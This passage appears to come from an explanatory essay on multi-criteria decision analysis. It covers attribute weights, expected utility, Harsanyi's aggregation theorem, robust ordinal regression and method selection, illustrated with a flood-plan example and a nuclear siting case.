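Each function now runs from 0 for the worst level considered to 1, or 100, for the best. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook describes how to build such a model when the sources are values. The analyst checks independence, finds the functions and then sets the weights.

The last step, setting weights, is easy to misunderstand. A weight depends on how far apart the worst and best levels are as well as on general importance, so a familiar statement such as "safety is more important than cost" is not enough to set one. In Morton's example, a buyer is choosing between houses that cost from £120,000 to £220,000 and measure from 500 to 700 square feet. He asks her to start with the cheap, small house and raise its price until she likes it no better than the expensive, large one. Suppose she stops at £180,000. That price scores 50 on her cost scale, so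 going from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth 50 cost points. It is worth as much to her as 200 extra square feet, which is 100 size points. One size point is therefore worth half a cost point, and size gets a weight of 0.5 if cost has a weight of 1.

Now suppose a 900-square-foot house comes on the market, and the buyer values each extra square foot equally. The 100 size points now cover 400 square feet instead of 200, so each point is worth twice as much to her and the weight on size has to rise from 0.5 to 1. The analyst has only rescaled the points, and the buyer cares about space as much as she did before.

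In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) describes a trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for achieving less on another. Morton suggests "swing" questions. A house buyer imagines a house with the worst level of every attribute and says which attribute she would most like to swing from worst to best. She then says how much each of the other improvements is worth compared with that one.

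People don't adjust their weights well to the range of outcomes, even when the questions encourage it. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), participants who rated importance directly didn't adjust their weights to the range at all. Swing and trade-off questions led participants to adjust their weights, but less than they should have.

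The same mistake can change the result for the flood plans. Suppose the town rules out plan c, and the analyst stretches the remaining scores so that each row again runs from 0 to 100.

| | a | b | d | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 100 | 83⅓ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Source 3 | 100 | 16⅔ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total without weights | 200 | 200 | 60 | |
| Total with weights | 120 | 160 | 60 | |

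Without weights, b loses its 40-point lead, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining plans cover only 60 of the original 100 points under sources 1 and 3, so weighting those two sources by 0.6 restores the lead.

### Scenarios: probabilities as weights

When the sources are scenarios, xₛ stands for the outcome of plan x in scenario s. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's preferences fit this version of the sum:

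V(x) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here pₛ is her probability for scenario s and u is her utility for an outcome. The theory is called subjective expected utility because both the probabilities and the utilities come from her own preferences. According to Bouyssou and Vincke, the sure-thing principle plays the same role for scenarios that independence plays for values. If two plans would have the same outcome when the river rises slowly, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that outcome is.

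A general additive model could have a different utility function for each scenario. Savage imposes further conditions to get a single one. The client's ranking of outcomes must not change with the scenario, and changing the prize must not change which of two events she would rather bet on. These conditions separate her beliefs about the river from her feelings about floods and determine her probabilities uniquely, but the proof also requires events that can be divided as finely as one likes, which three flood scenarios don't provide. In practice, an analyst can ask whether the client would rather win a prize if the river rises fast or if a spinner stops on red, and adjust the red area until she is indifferent. The red share of the spinner is then her probability of a fast rise.

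If the flood-plan scores are utilities on one scale, adding them without weights treats the three scenarios as equally likely. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, plan a has an expected utility of 64 and plan b has 60, so the recommendation changes.

But setting the worst plan in every scenario to 0 and the best to 100 doesn't put utilities on one scale. Suppose the best and worst plans differ by €1 million of damage when the river rises slowly and €50 million when it rises fast, and that utility falls evenly with damage. After this rescaling, one point in the fast scenario represents fifty times as much damage as one point in the slow scenario. Multiplying by the scenarios' probabilities wouldn't correct this, because they measure only how likely each scenario is.

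Bouyssou and Vincke report that people in many experiments consistently violate the conditions behind expected utility. An analyst may still think that a good decision should satisfy those conditions, but she has to expect that some clients will give answers that no combination of probabilities and utilities can fit.

### Stakeholders: Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding utilities across people. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each alternative a known probability. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, we can assign numbers to the alternatives so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and their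 zero point and unit are arbitrary.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out the premises:

- Every individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So do the preferences of a social observer, who ranks the lotteries for the group as a whole.
- If every individual finds lottery p at least as good as q, so does the observer. If at least one of them also strictly prefers p, the observer does too.

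It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

V = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + c

All the weights can be positive. They are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

The proof begins with the third premise, which implies that two lotteries are equally good for the observer if they give everyone the same expected utilities. The observer's utility therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of her utilities for the two lotteries, and the observer's utility must also be the average of its values for them. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

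This rules out a preference for equal utilities. Suppose one plan gives two people utilities of 100 and 0, another gives them 0 and 100, and a third gives them 50 each. An observer might consider the first two equally good and the third better. But a coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 50, so both people are indifferent between the toss and the third plan, and the observer must be too. Since the toss is only as good as the first two plans, the third can't be better. Someone who cares about equality can reject the third premise or deny that the observer should follow expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond did the latter in 1967, arguing that a coin toss may be fairer than choosing one person to benefit.

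Harsanyi regarded the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't mention well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries, and in a passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), Sen complains that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. John Weymark later put the objection in formal terms. Expected utility theory starts from an ordering of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of the utilities represents that ordering equally well. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) summarizes the problem by saying that the theory is ordinal but utilitarianism needs cardinal utility, meaning numbers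 whose differences are meaningful.

The difference can affect a decision. Suppose two people dislike risk, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their levels of well-being. One plan gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A utilitarian who adds up well-being prefers the first plan, by 100 to 72. The utilities are 10 and 0 under the first plan and 6 and 6 under the second, so with equal weights the second plan has the larger sum in Harsanyi's theorem, by 12 to 10.

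Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted the premises, he would have to choose policies by adding up these utilities anyway, and that refusing to call them welfare was a "camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory existed, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise, and the dispute is largely about words. This defence fails if people can compare their gains in well-being without thinking about risk, as Sen believed and as the square-root example assumes.

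Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without redefining well-being. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that one can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove, under some technical assumptions, that each person's well-being must be one of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. This is because the ranking now follows both total well-being and a weighted sum of utilities, which is possible only if each person's well-being, plotted against her utility, forms a straight line. But the assumption about lotteries rules out the square-root example, so someone who finds that example plausible has little reason to accept the assumption.

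Even if the utilities measure well-being, the theorem allows unequal weights. The weights also depend on the unit chosen for each person's utilities, so equal weights don't by themselves mean equal treatment. Greaves accepts this criticism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin call their own conclusion *weighted* utilitarianism. A town that adds up the scores of farmers, shopkeepers and its insurer still has to decide how much a point from each should count.

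Karni and Weymark get equal weights by adding a premise about impartiality. They scale each person's utilities from 0 for her worst alternative to 1 for her best, and use the gaps between utilities to measure strength of preference. Under the premise, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the observer must be indifferent too. The observer must then rank lotteries by the unweighted sum of these utilities, a rule called relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that comparing people on this scale is a moral judgement, and that it treats everyone as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

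If the scores in the flood table are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, relative utilitarianism justifies the original totals, because every row already runs from its worst plan to its best. But it also justifies the tie between a and b when the town drops plan c and stretches the rows again. If the rows stood for values, the analyst could correct that tie by changing the weights. A relative utilitarian can't do this for people, because she holds that the stretched scores are what makes them comparable. She could avoid the tie by setting the scales on a fixed set of alternatives, but she would then have to explain why that set should include a plan the town has ruled out.

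## The view that only shared conclusions should be asserted

The town may have no good answer to how much a point from each source should count. An analyst can then consider every answer that seems defensible, assert only the comparisons that hold under all of them, and leave the other pairs of plans incomparable.

This view is attractive because no conclusion depends on a number that nobody can justify. People who disagree about the weights can all accept the comparisons that hold under every weighting they propose, and may find that their disagreement makes no difference to the choice. The analyst can also use the incomparable pairs to identify where she needs more information.

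### Dominance as a rule

In the most cautious version, the analyst makes x at least as good as y only if every source does. The final relation is the set of pairs that all the sources' relations have in common:

R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

This rule uses only orderings and needs no common unit. Its result is transitive whenever the sources' relations are, and how it compares two plans doesn't depend on which other plans are listed. Adding the inferior copy of plan a, which changed the ranking under Borda's rule, would therefore not change how the original plans compare.

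A weakness of dominance is that it compares so few pairs. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, call the relation "usually very poor". Dominance settles only one of the six pairs of flood plans. If every ranking were equally likely, three sources would agree on a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten sources would agree once in 512 times. A single source can also block a conclusion, however slight its preference. The oligarchy theorems, discussed later, connect this kind of power with the demand for transitivity.

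### Partial comparability

Dominance does not use anything the analyst knows about how the sources' scales compare. Amartya Sen thought that economists had considered only two extremes, in which people's gains and losses are either fully comparable or not comparable at all. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) developed a continuum of assumptions between them.

Sen (1999) later illustrated the idea with the burning of Rome. We can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing exactly how to convert one person's utility into another's. As a made-up example, suppose Nero gained 100 points of utility and a million other Romans lost 50 each. The fire was a net gain only if one of Nero's points was worth more than 500,000 of anyone else's.

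Let vᵢ(x) be the score of x under source i, and let wᵢ be the worth of one of that source's points. Under partial comparability, x is at least as good as y if

w₁[v₁(x) − v₁(y)] + … + wₙ[vₙ(x) − vₙ(y)] ≥ 0

for every admissible list of weights. If all positive weights are admissible, the result is dominance. If only one list is admissible, the result is a complete ranking. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the admissible lists in Sen's model as a convex cone. This means that multiplying every weight by the same positive number, or mixing two admissible lists, always gives another admissible list.

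Suppose a point from one source is worth at most k times a point from another. Each comparison of the flood plans below holds up to a certain value of k.

| Comparison | Largest k at which it holds |
|---|---|
| b over d | no limit |
| a over d | 2 |
| b over c | 16/9, about 1.78 |
| b over a | 5/3, about 1.67 |
| a over c | 10/7, about 1.43 |
| c over d | 10/7, about 1.43 |

Each limit comes from the weights least favourable to the comparison. Plan b does worst against plan a when points from sources 1 and 3 are worth k and points from source 2 are worth 1. Plan b's lead is then 100 − 10k − 50k, which stays at or above zero until k passes 5/3.

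When k is 1, the comparisons form the ranking b, a, c, d. As k grows, fewer comparisons hold, until only those based on dominance remain. But b is at least as good as every other plan when k is at most 5/3, so the town can choose it without agreeing on an exact rate. This fits Sen's claim that rather limited comparability is often enough for a decision.

The analyst still has to defend the limit. She can recommend b if k is 1.6, but at 1.7 she can no longer compare b with a. Pivato argues that people make rough comparisons of well-being, for example when they judge whether therapy or an education would leave their future selves better off. He adds that some policy questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague, require only rough comparisons. These are good reasons to allow some comparisons, but they don't help the analyst choose between 1.6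 and 1.7.

The same approach can handle disagreement about inequality. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, use a set of evaluation functions that may differ in how strongly they favour equality. For example, adding well-being ranked the earlier plan with well-being of 100 and 0 above the plan with 36 each, while adding the square roots of well-being reversed that ranking. A group that allows both functions must leave those plans incomparable, though it can still rank a third plan, with 60 for each person, above both.

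### Conclusions from the client's own choices

When the sources are values, a client may find it hard to state weights or even limits on the weights. In Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński's method, robust ordinal regression, she instead compares a few alternatives that she knows well. The analyst then considers every additive value function that reproduces her answers. Earlier methods used only one of these functions, although another may rank the remaining alternatives differently.

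The method produces two relations. In the necessary relation, x is at least as good as y if every compatible function gives x a total at least as high as y's. In the possible relation, x is at least as good as y if at least one compatible function does.

Greco (2018), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression*, has an example with students that shows how a few answers can settle other comparisons. Three of the students have these grades:

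| | Mathematics | Physics | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 4 | medium | medium | medium |
| Student 5 | good | good | bad |
| Student 6 | medium | bad | good |

The client prefers student 4 to student 5 and student 5 to student 6, so every compatible function puts student 4 above student 6. Since these two have the same grade in mathematics, she must care more about the step from bad to medium in physics than about the step from medium to good in literature. That settles the comparison between any other two students who differ in just this way, even if she has never thought about them.

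Greco lists these properties of the two relations, and reports a proof by Alfio Giarlotta and himself that they characterize the pair:

- If x is necessarily at least as good as y, it is also possibly at least as good.
- The necessary relation is transitive, and every alternative is at least as good as itself.
- If x is necessarily at least as good as y, and y is possibly at least as good as z, then x is possibly at least as good as z. The same holds with "necessarily" and "possibly" exchanged in the two premises.
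- For any x and y, either x is necessarily at least as good as y or y is possibly at least as good as x.

The possible relation is complete, since any one compatible function compares every pair, but it need not be transitive. If the sources can have any weights in the flood plan example, d can rank above a when source 2 has most of the weight, and a can rank above b when source 1 does, but d cannot rank above b under any weights.

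Before the client answers any questions, the necessary relation is just dominance. Each answer that dominance doesn't already imply adds at least one pair to the necessary relation and removes at least one from the possible relation, so the two move closer together.

The analyst can compute both by linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints:

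1. She treats the value of each relevant level of each attribute as an unknown. A better level can't have a lower value, the worst levels have value 0, and the values of the best levels add up to 1.
2. For each stated preference for x over y, she requires the total U(x) to exceed U(y) by at least a tiny positive amount. For each stated indifference, she requires equal totals.
3. For each pair she wants to compare, she finds the smallest possible value of U(x) − U(y). If it is zero or more, x is necessarily at least as good as y.
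4. She then finds the largest possible value. If that is zero or more, x is possibly at least as good as y.

### The flood plans with uncertain weights

*Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Kadziński, Badura and Figueira, 2019) also gives a simpler version, in which only the weights are unknown. They must be at least zero and add up to 1. For the flood plans, this means accepting the gaps within each row and leaving open how much each row counts. The table shows how far one plan's weighted total can be above or below another's.

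| Difference | Formula | Range with free weights | Range if no weight exceeds ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 10w₁ − 100w₂ + 50w₃ | −100 to 50 | −45 to 30 |
| a − c | 100w₁ − 30w₂ − 40w₃ | −40 to 100 | −35 to 35 |
| a − d | 60(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) | −60 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| b − c | 90w₁ + 70w₂ − 90w₃ | −90 to 90 | −10 to 80 |
| b − d | 50w₁ + 40w₂ + 10w₃ | 10 to 50 | 25 to 45 |
| c − d | −40w₁ − 30w₂ + 100w₃ | −40 to 100 | −35 to 35 |

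This problem is small enough to solve by hand. A linear formula reaches its extremes at the corners of the permitted region. Each corner puts all the weight on one source if the weights are uncapped, or half the weight on each of two sources if no weight can exceed one half.

If the weights are unrestricted, the only shared conclusion is that b ranks above d. The limit on the weights adds that a ranks above d. Because the weights sum to 1, the difference between a and d is 60(1 − 2w₂), which is negative only if source 2 has more than half the weight, and the limit prevents that. No other pair is settled.

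The new comparison also depends on the gaps between scores. If source 1 gave d a score of 80 instead of 40, it would still rank the options in the same order, but d would beat a by 20 points with weights of ½, ½ and 0.

A client may find a few complete rankings easier to understand than a partial relation. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) gives a procedure for finding a small set of value functions that together reproduce the necessary relation and its incomparabilities. Two value functions are enough for the flood plans under the limit. Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give the ranking b, a, d, c, while weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give c, a, b, d. Both rankings place a and b above d, but they order every other pair differently.

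### Agreement for different reasons

When the sources are scenarios, the weights are probabilities. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person considers x at least as good as y only if x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every probability distribution she finds plausible. A group of such people has to decide how to treat pairs of options that its members leave unranked.

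In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in another. Both think the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Neither politician can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain 10 from the reform at one end of that range. But the reform lowers the sum of their utilities by 40 in both states, so a group that adds utilities equally should prefer the status quo whatever the probability. Suppose a group says that one option is at least as good as another only if at least one member says so. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse enough, such a group must follow one person's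 tastes alone, unless everyone whose tastes count has the same single probability distribution.

Dominance can go wrong for a similar reason. Suppose Ann is sure that the probability is 0.8 and Bob is sure that it is 0.2. Each now expects to gain 10, so dominance favours the reform, but they agree only because they disagree about the probability. Economists call this spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura propose respecting unanimity only where people's tastes don't conflict over the relevant outcomes. So an analyst combining stakeholders' rankings needs to know something about the reasons for them, even when the rankings agree.

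### When the client still has to decide

One objection is that the town needs a flood plan, and a partial relation may not identify a single best plan. Even under the limit of one half, a, b and c each have the highest total for some permitted weights. The analyst can give the client this shortlist, but the client must still do the hardest part of choosing.

A series of such choices can also leave a town worse off. With free weights, b and a are incomparable, and so are a and d. A town that switches from b to a, and later from a to d, never moves to a plan worse than its current one, but every source ranks d below b. The town can avoid this by refusing any plan worse than one it has already given up, but then its options depend on its past choices.

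Asking another question is often better. Suppose the limit applies and the client says she prefers d to c. Since a and b are both at least as good as d, they must also be better than c. Her answer also settles the choice between a and b. Plan d can beat c only if source 3 has less than about 27% of the weight. Source 1 can have at most half, so source 2 must have more than about 23%, which is enough to put b ahead of a. The full ranking is therefore b, a, d, c. But if she prefers c to d, her answer settles no other comparison. Kadziński and colleagues show how to trace a conclusion back to the smallest set of answers that supports it, so a client who dislikes the conclusion can see which answer to reconsider.

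More answers also create more chances for contradiction. If the client prefers d to c and c to a, no weights within the limit fit both answers, because a is at least as good as d under all of them. Greco and colleagues suggest either tolerating some error or finding the smallest sets of answers whose removal would restore consistency. But the limit may be wrong rather than the client's answers, since weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which fall outside it, give totals of 48 for d, 44 for c and 12 for a.

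Answering questions also takes effort. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, spread the questions over short sessions in which the client ranks a few alternatives and places blank cards between them to show the size of the gaps. In their simulations, accuracy improved with more sessions. They treat answers as evidence that may contain errors, so the analysis can continue when answers contradict each other. However, the resulting conclusions are only more or less probable, whereas those from the necessary relation hold for every compatible function.

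If the client can't or won't answer more questions, the analyst can fall back on a second rule, the "most representative" value function described in Greco's slides. It maximizes the smallest gap between necessarily ranked alternatives, then minimizes the gaps between incomparable ones. Under the limit, this gives weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the flood plans. Plans a and b tie on 68 points, c scores 36 and d scores 32.

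Another rule counts how often each plan comes first across all the permitted weights. Plan b comes first for about 70% of them, a for 21% and c for 8%. This method assumes that all permitted weights are equally likely, which the client never said. Grillo and Zappalà object that it does not reflect how confident she was in her answers. The two fallback rules also give different answers on whether b is better than a. The town needs this comparison most, and the analyst had declined to make it without further evidence.

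## Settling the questions before choosing a rule

The rules described so far give different results for the flood plans even when applied to the same table. Colorni and Tsoukiàs don't think any one rule is best in general. They want the analyst to find out what the client can say about her preferences and use the answers to narrow the choice. They also object that most training covers the methods without considering clients' problems, so a new analyst learns to build a value function before she learns to recognise a problem that suits one.

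### What only the client can supply

The framework starts from what Colorni and Tsoukiàs call primitives, which are pieces of information that the analyst can get only from the client, by questioning her or observing her choices. The main primitives are the kind of answer she wants, the considerations that matter to her, and her preferences.

They treat every decision problem as dividing A into classes, which gives four kinds of answer. If the classes are ordered, the town could rank the flood plans against each other or rate each one against an outside standard, such as a legal safety limit. If the classes have no order, it could cluster similar plans or assign each plan to the department that would build it. Choosing one plan counts as a ranking with two classes, the chosen plan and the rest.

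The primitives limit which methods the analyst can use. For example, the analyst can't calculate expected utilities if the client's answers give no basis for constructing probabilities of how fast the river will rise. The answers can also determine whether there is a conflict to resolve. In one of the paper's examples, a client wants to open as few facilities as possible in a city of 20 districts, where each facility serves the districts around it. If she insists on serving every district, coverage is a constraint, and the analyst minimises the number of facilities that meets it. If she will accept less than full coverage, coverage becomes a second value that conflicts with opening few facilities, and the analyst has two preference relations to combine.

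Some familiar kinds of information are not primitives. Suppose the client says four things about the flood plans:

- Plan b is better than plan d.
- Plan c meets the national safety standard.
- Safety is more important than cost.
- She prefers b to a more strongly than she prefers a to c.

Only the first two express primitives. Colorni and Tsoukiàs argue that an analyst can derive importance and strength of preference from simpler comparisons like these. She may still ask about importance and strength directly if that is easier, but she does not have to.

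### Deriving importance and strength of preference

To argue about importance, Colorni and Tsoukiàs consider two groups of sources, H and G, where the preferences under one don't depend on the other. The analyst looks for alternatives x and y such that x is preferred under H, y is preferred under G, and the client prefers x overall. They conclude that only the greater importance of H could justify her preference.

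The flood plans provide a counterexample. Suppose the client's overall preference follows the unweighted totals. She prefers b to a, although sources 1 and 3 favour a, so source 2 must be more important than sources 1 and 3 together. She also prefers a to d, although source 2 favours d, so sources 1 and 3 together must be more important than source 2. These conclusions contradict each other, even though the totals satisfy independence, the condition the argument requires. The two comparisons differ in the size of source 2's preference, which puts b 100 points above a but d only 60 points above a.

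The inference is valid if the overall preference depends only on which sources are on each side, as in weighted majority, because the same group then always wins against the same opponents. But an analyst who knows that only the sides matter already knows that the sizes of the differences don't, which is one of the things she was supposed to find out.

An analyst can get weights from swing questions, which compare imaginary alternatives, instead of asking how important safety is in the abstract. But the weights apply only to the ranges those questions covered.

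Colorni and Tsoukiàs derive von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities from choices between lotteries and treat the differences between these utilities as strengths of preference. This interpretation is open to Sen's objection to Harsanyi.

### The five checks

Before combining any relations, the analyst should settle five matters:

1. Can she measure preference differences for a single source? If not, she has only orderings, and adding scores would give weight to gaps that mean nothing.
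2. Can she compare a difference for one source with a difference for another? If so, she can set trade-offs and bring all the sources onto one scale.
3. Do the preferences under each source stay the same whatever happens under the others? Additive models require this, and without it she needs a model that allows for interactions.
4. Does the client have explicit reasons against an alternative, beyond a lack of reasons for it? If so, the rule has to handle them separately, for example as vetoes.
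5. Which properties must the method and its result have? The client may want a method that she can explain to others, for example, or one that treats all stakeholders alike.

The town could answer that it can't measure differences, that the sources are independent and that nobody has a veto. These answers rule out the unweighted totals but leave majority, which recommends no plan, Borda's rule, which recommends b, and Kemeny's rule, which recommends a.

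If the answer to the first two checks is yes, even more rules are available. The analyst may now add the scores, but she may also ignore the gaps between them and count positions as before, using Borda's rule. To exclude that rule, she needs a further principle, such as that a rule should use all the meaningful information available. The checks are therefore more useful for excluding unsuitable rules than for choosing one.

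Questions about preferences can also improve the list of alternatives, which no aggregation rule does. Alice, the researcher deciding whether to submit a conference paper, has three options and three conflicting rankings. When the analyst separates the cost of reserving a ticket from the cost of buying it, she gains a fourth option, which is to pay a small fee to hold the current price until she hears from the conference. This option ranks second in all three scenarios. Colorni and Tsoukiàs think she would probably take it, since she risks only the fee.

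### How many methods are there?

Colorni and Tsoukiàs claim that the number of "archetypal" methods is finite, because there are finitely many kinds of primitives and possible answers to the checks. The first four checks have yes-or-no answers, which makes 16 combinations. If the analyst makes the second check only after a yes to the first, there are 12.

The fifth check is harder to count. Colorni and Tsoukiàs state that it involves a finite number of properties, but they give no list and no proof. A list of five properties, each of which the client could require or not, would turn 12 combinations into 384. Some of these combinations would allow no rule, because the required properties are incompatible, and others would allow many. The list might also be infinite, since a client could require that x outrank y whenever sources with 60% of the weight support it, or 61%, or any other share.

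Colorni and Tsoukiàs could answer that these are variations on one archetype, and they accept that each archetype has many variations. But then the result is close to true by definition, because sorting methods by a fixed number of yes-or-no questions always gives a finite number of classes, however many methods there are. A short set of questions that collects everything an analyst needs would be more useful, and they leave that as an open problem.

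### Starting from the result

Roy and Słowiński (2013), in *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method*, begin with the type of result the client needs, because this shortens the list of candidate methods before anyone discusses scales or trade-offs. They distinguish five types:

- a score for each alternative
- a complete or partial ranking without scores
- a small subset from which the client makes the final choice
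- an assignment of each alternative to a category that already exists
- a subset with some useful property, such as being undominated, for further analysis

A bank that receives loan applications every day can't usefully rank them, because it hasn't seen tomorrow's. It needs a method that assigns each application to a category as it arrives. A town choosing one flood plan could use any method that gives scores, a ranking or a shortlist.

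The analyst narrows the list with five further questions. Two correspond roughly to Colorni and Tsoukiàs's checks: whether the scales have the properties the method requires, and whether the values interact. The third is whether good performance on some values may compensate for bad performance on others. The last two, which are more practical, are whether she can obtain the preference information the method needs and how she should handle imprecise data. If several methods remain, she considers whether the people involved can understand them, whether they accept any axioms behind them, and which weaknesses would do harm in this case.

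In some of the real cases that Roy and Słowiński describe, the practical questions determined the choice of method. When the Paris transport authority evaluated 12 proposed metro extensions, its analysts could get no information on the relative importance of the criteria, so they developed ELECTRE IV, which doesn't use weights. A children's hospital in Ottawa wanted help assessing abdominal pain in its emergency room, but again the analysts couldn't elicit weights. Instead, they derived "if…, then…" rules from the records of 647 patients whom doctors had already sorted into three groups (discharge, surgical consultation and observation).

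Roy and Słowiński deny that such questions can be answered with a simple yes or no. They also doubt that choosing a method can be turned into a formal decision problem, and they judge the few attempts up to 1998 unsuccessful. When no existing method fits the answers, an analyst with enough time, money and skill can design a new one. Otherwise she has to go back and accept less satisfactory answers. The available methods then influence how she describes the client's preferences, which is the reverse of what Colorni and Tsoukiàs intended.

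In 2022, Marco Cinelli and colleagues published a selection program that compares an analyst's description of a problem with more than 200 methods. It can propose several suitable methods, and it offers advice when none matches the whole description. Because it compares so many characteristics, it can separate rules that the four yes-or-no checks group together. Its advice still depends on the analyst describing the client's preferences correctly.

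### Nine nuclear sites and two methods

In 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System commissioned a study of possible sites for a nuclear power station. *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest* (Keeney and Nair, 1976) describes how consultants reduced a search area of about 170,000 square miles to nine sites and compared them using utility functions. *Comparison of two decision-aid models applied to a nuclear power plant siting* (Roy and Bouyssou, 1986) repeats the comparison with ELECTRE III, which calculates, for each pair of sites, how credible it is that one is at least as good as the other.

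Both studies used six values: the radiation hazard to people nearby, the loss of salmon, other biological damage, the effects on local communities, the length of power lines through sensitive land, and cost.

The consultants answered the preference questions on the client's behalf. The team members who knew most about each value supplied its utility function, and five members set the trade-offs. These five would accept a rise in yearly cost from $20 million to $40 million to save all 100,000 salmon in a river, and a rise from $5 million to $40 million to lower the population factor from 0.20 to 0. The population factor is an official index of how many people live near a site. To test independence, they repeated the salmon question with the other four values first at their best levels and then at their worst. After a series of such questions, they judged that no trade-off between two values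 depended on the levels of the others.

The resulting weights were 0.400 for cost, 0.358 for the population factor, 0.218 for salmon, 0.104 for local communities, 0.059 for power lines and 0.013 for other biological damage. Because these add up to 1.152 instead of 1, a simple weighted sum would not fit. Keeney and Nair used a multiplicative formula:

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kk₆u₆)

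U is the total utility of a site, each uᵢ is its utility on one value and each kᵢ is that value's weight. The constant k, about −0.33 here, makes U equal 1 when every value is at its best. Because k is negative, an improvement on one value adds less to U when the others are already good.

The weights depend on the ranges here too. Keeney and Nair note that cost might not have come first if its worst level had been less than $40 million a year.

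Roy and Bouyssou had no access to the client or the experts, so they reused the published data and supplied the missing judgements themselves. They treated small differences as unreliable. For example, sites with 9 and 10 miles of power line count as equally good, and a site is definitely better only if its line is two to three miles shorter. They worked out eight sets of importance weights from the trade-offs implied by the utility function. They also let three values (population, salmon and cost) veto a conclusion, and acknowledged that the veto levels mainly reflect their own view of the problem. They then ran the method with more than 100 sets of parameters.

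The table gives their recalculation of the utilities and a summary of their ELECTRE III results.

| Site | Utility | Rank by utility | Position under ELECTRE III |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.926 | 1 | First |
| S2 | 0.920 | 2 | Just behind S3 |
| S1 | 0.885 | 3 | Near the bottom |
| S4 | 0.883 | 4 | Just behind S3 |
| S8 | 0.872 | 5 | Just behind S3 |
| S9 | 0.871 | 6 | Middle, unstable |
| S7 | 0.862 | 7 | Middle, unstable |
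| S5 | 0.813 | 8 | Near the bottom |
| S6 | 0.804 | 9 | Near the bottom |

Keeney and Nair's original study includes S5 among its six best sites, but S5 comes eighth in this recalculation, so the two papers may differ in their labels or some of their data.

The methods agree on S3 but disagree sharply about S1, which matters because the client wanted to know which sites to study further and which to drop. S1 does very well on four values, including cost, but worst of all nine sites on population and salmon. Under the utility model, its strengths make up for its weaknesses. The sites' population factors run only from 0.011 to 0.057, and with a weight of 0.358, differences in population can change total utility by at most about 0.08. ELECTRE III limits such compensation, so it ranks S1 low and favours S8, a site with no extreme weaknesses. Roy and Bouyssou found that changing the veto levels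 within a fairly wide range had little effect, but every version they ran restricted compensation in some way.

Whether S1 deserved further study therefore depends on whether low cost and other advantages could make up for its effects on people and salmon. The consultants' trade-offs imply that they could, but Roy and Bouyssou assumed limits to such compensation. Neither team asked the power system's managers about this, and Keeney and Nair recommended further work to include the managers' preferences.

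The agreement on S3 is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Roy and Bouyssou point out, S3 seems a good site on simple inspection. Hartog, Hinloopen and Nijkamp reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A sensitivity analysis of multicriteria choice-methods*. They applied three classes of qualitative methods to the choice of a nuclear site and found that some sensitivity to the method was unavoidable, but that the final ranking was reasonably stable across a set of good methods. A client whose leading alternative stays the same under every defensible method has less need to choose between them. But she can't know this in advance, and similar rankings don't establish that the methods suited the problem. Roy and Słowiński consider it a mistake to compare methods mainly by their results.

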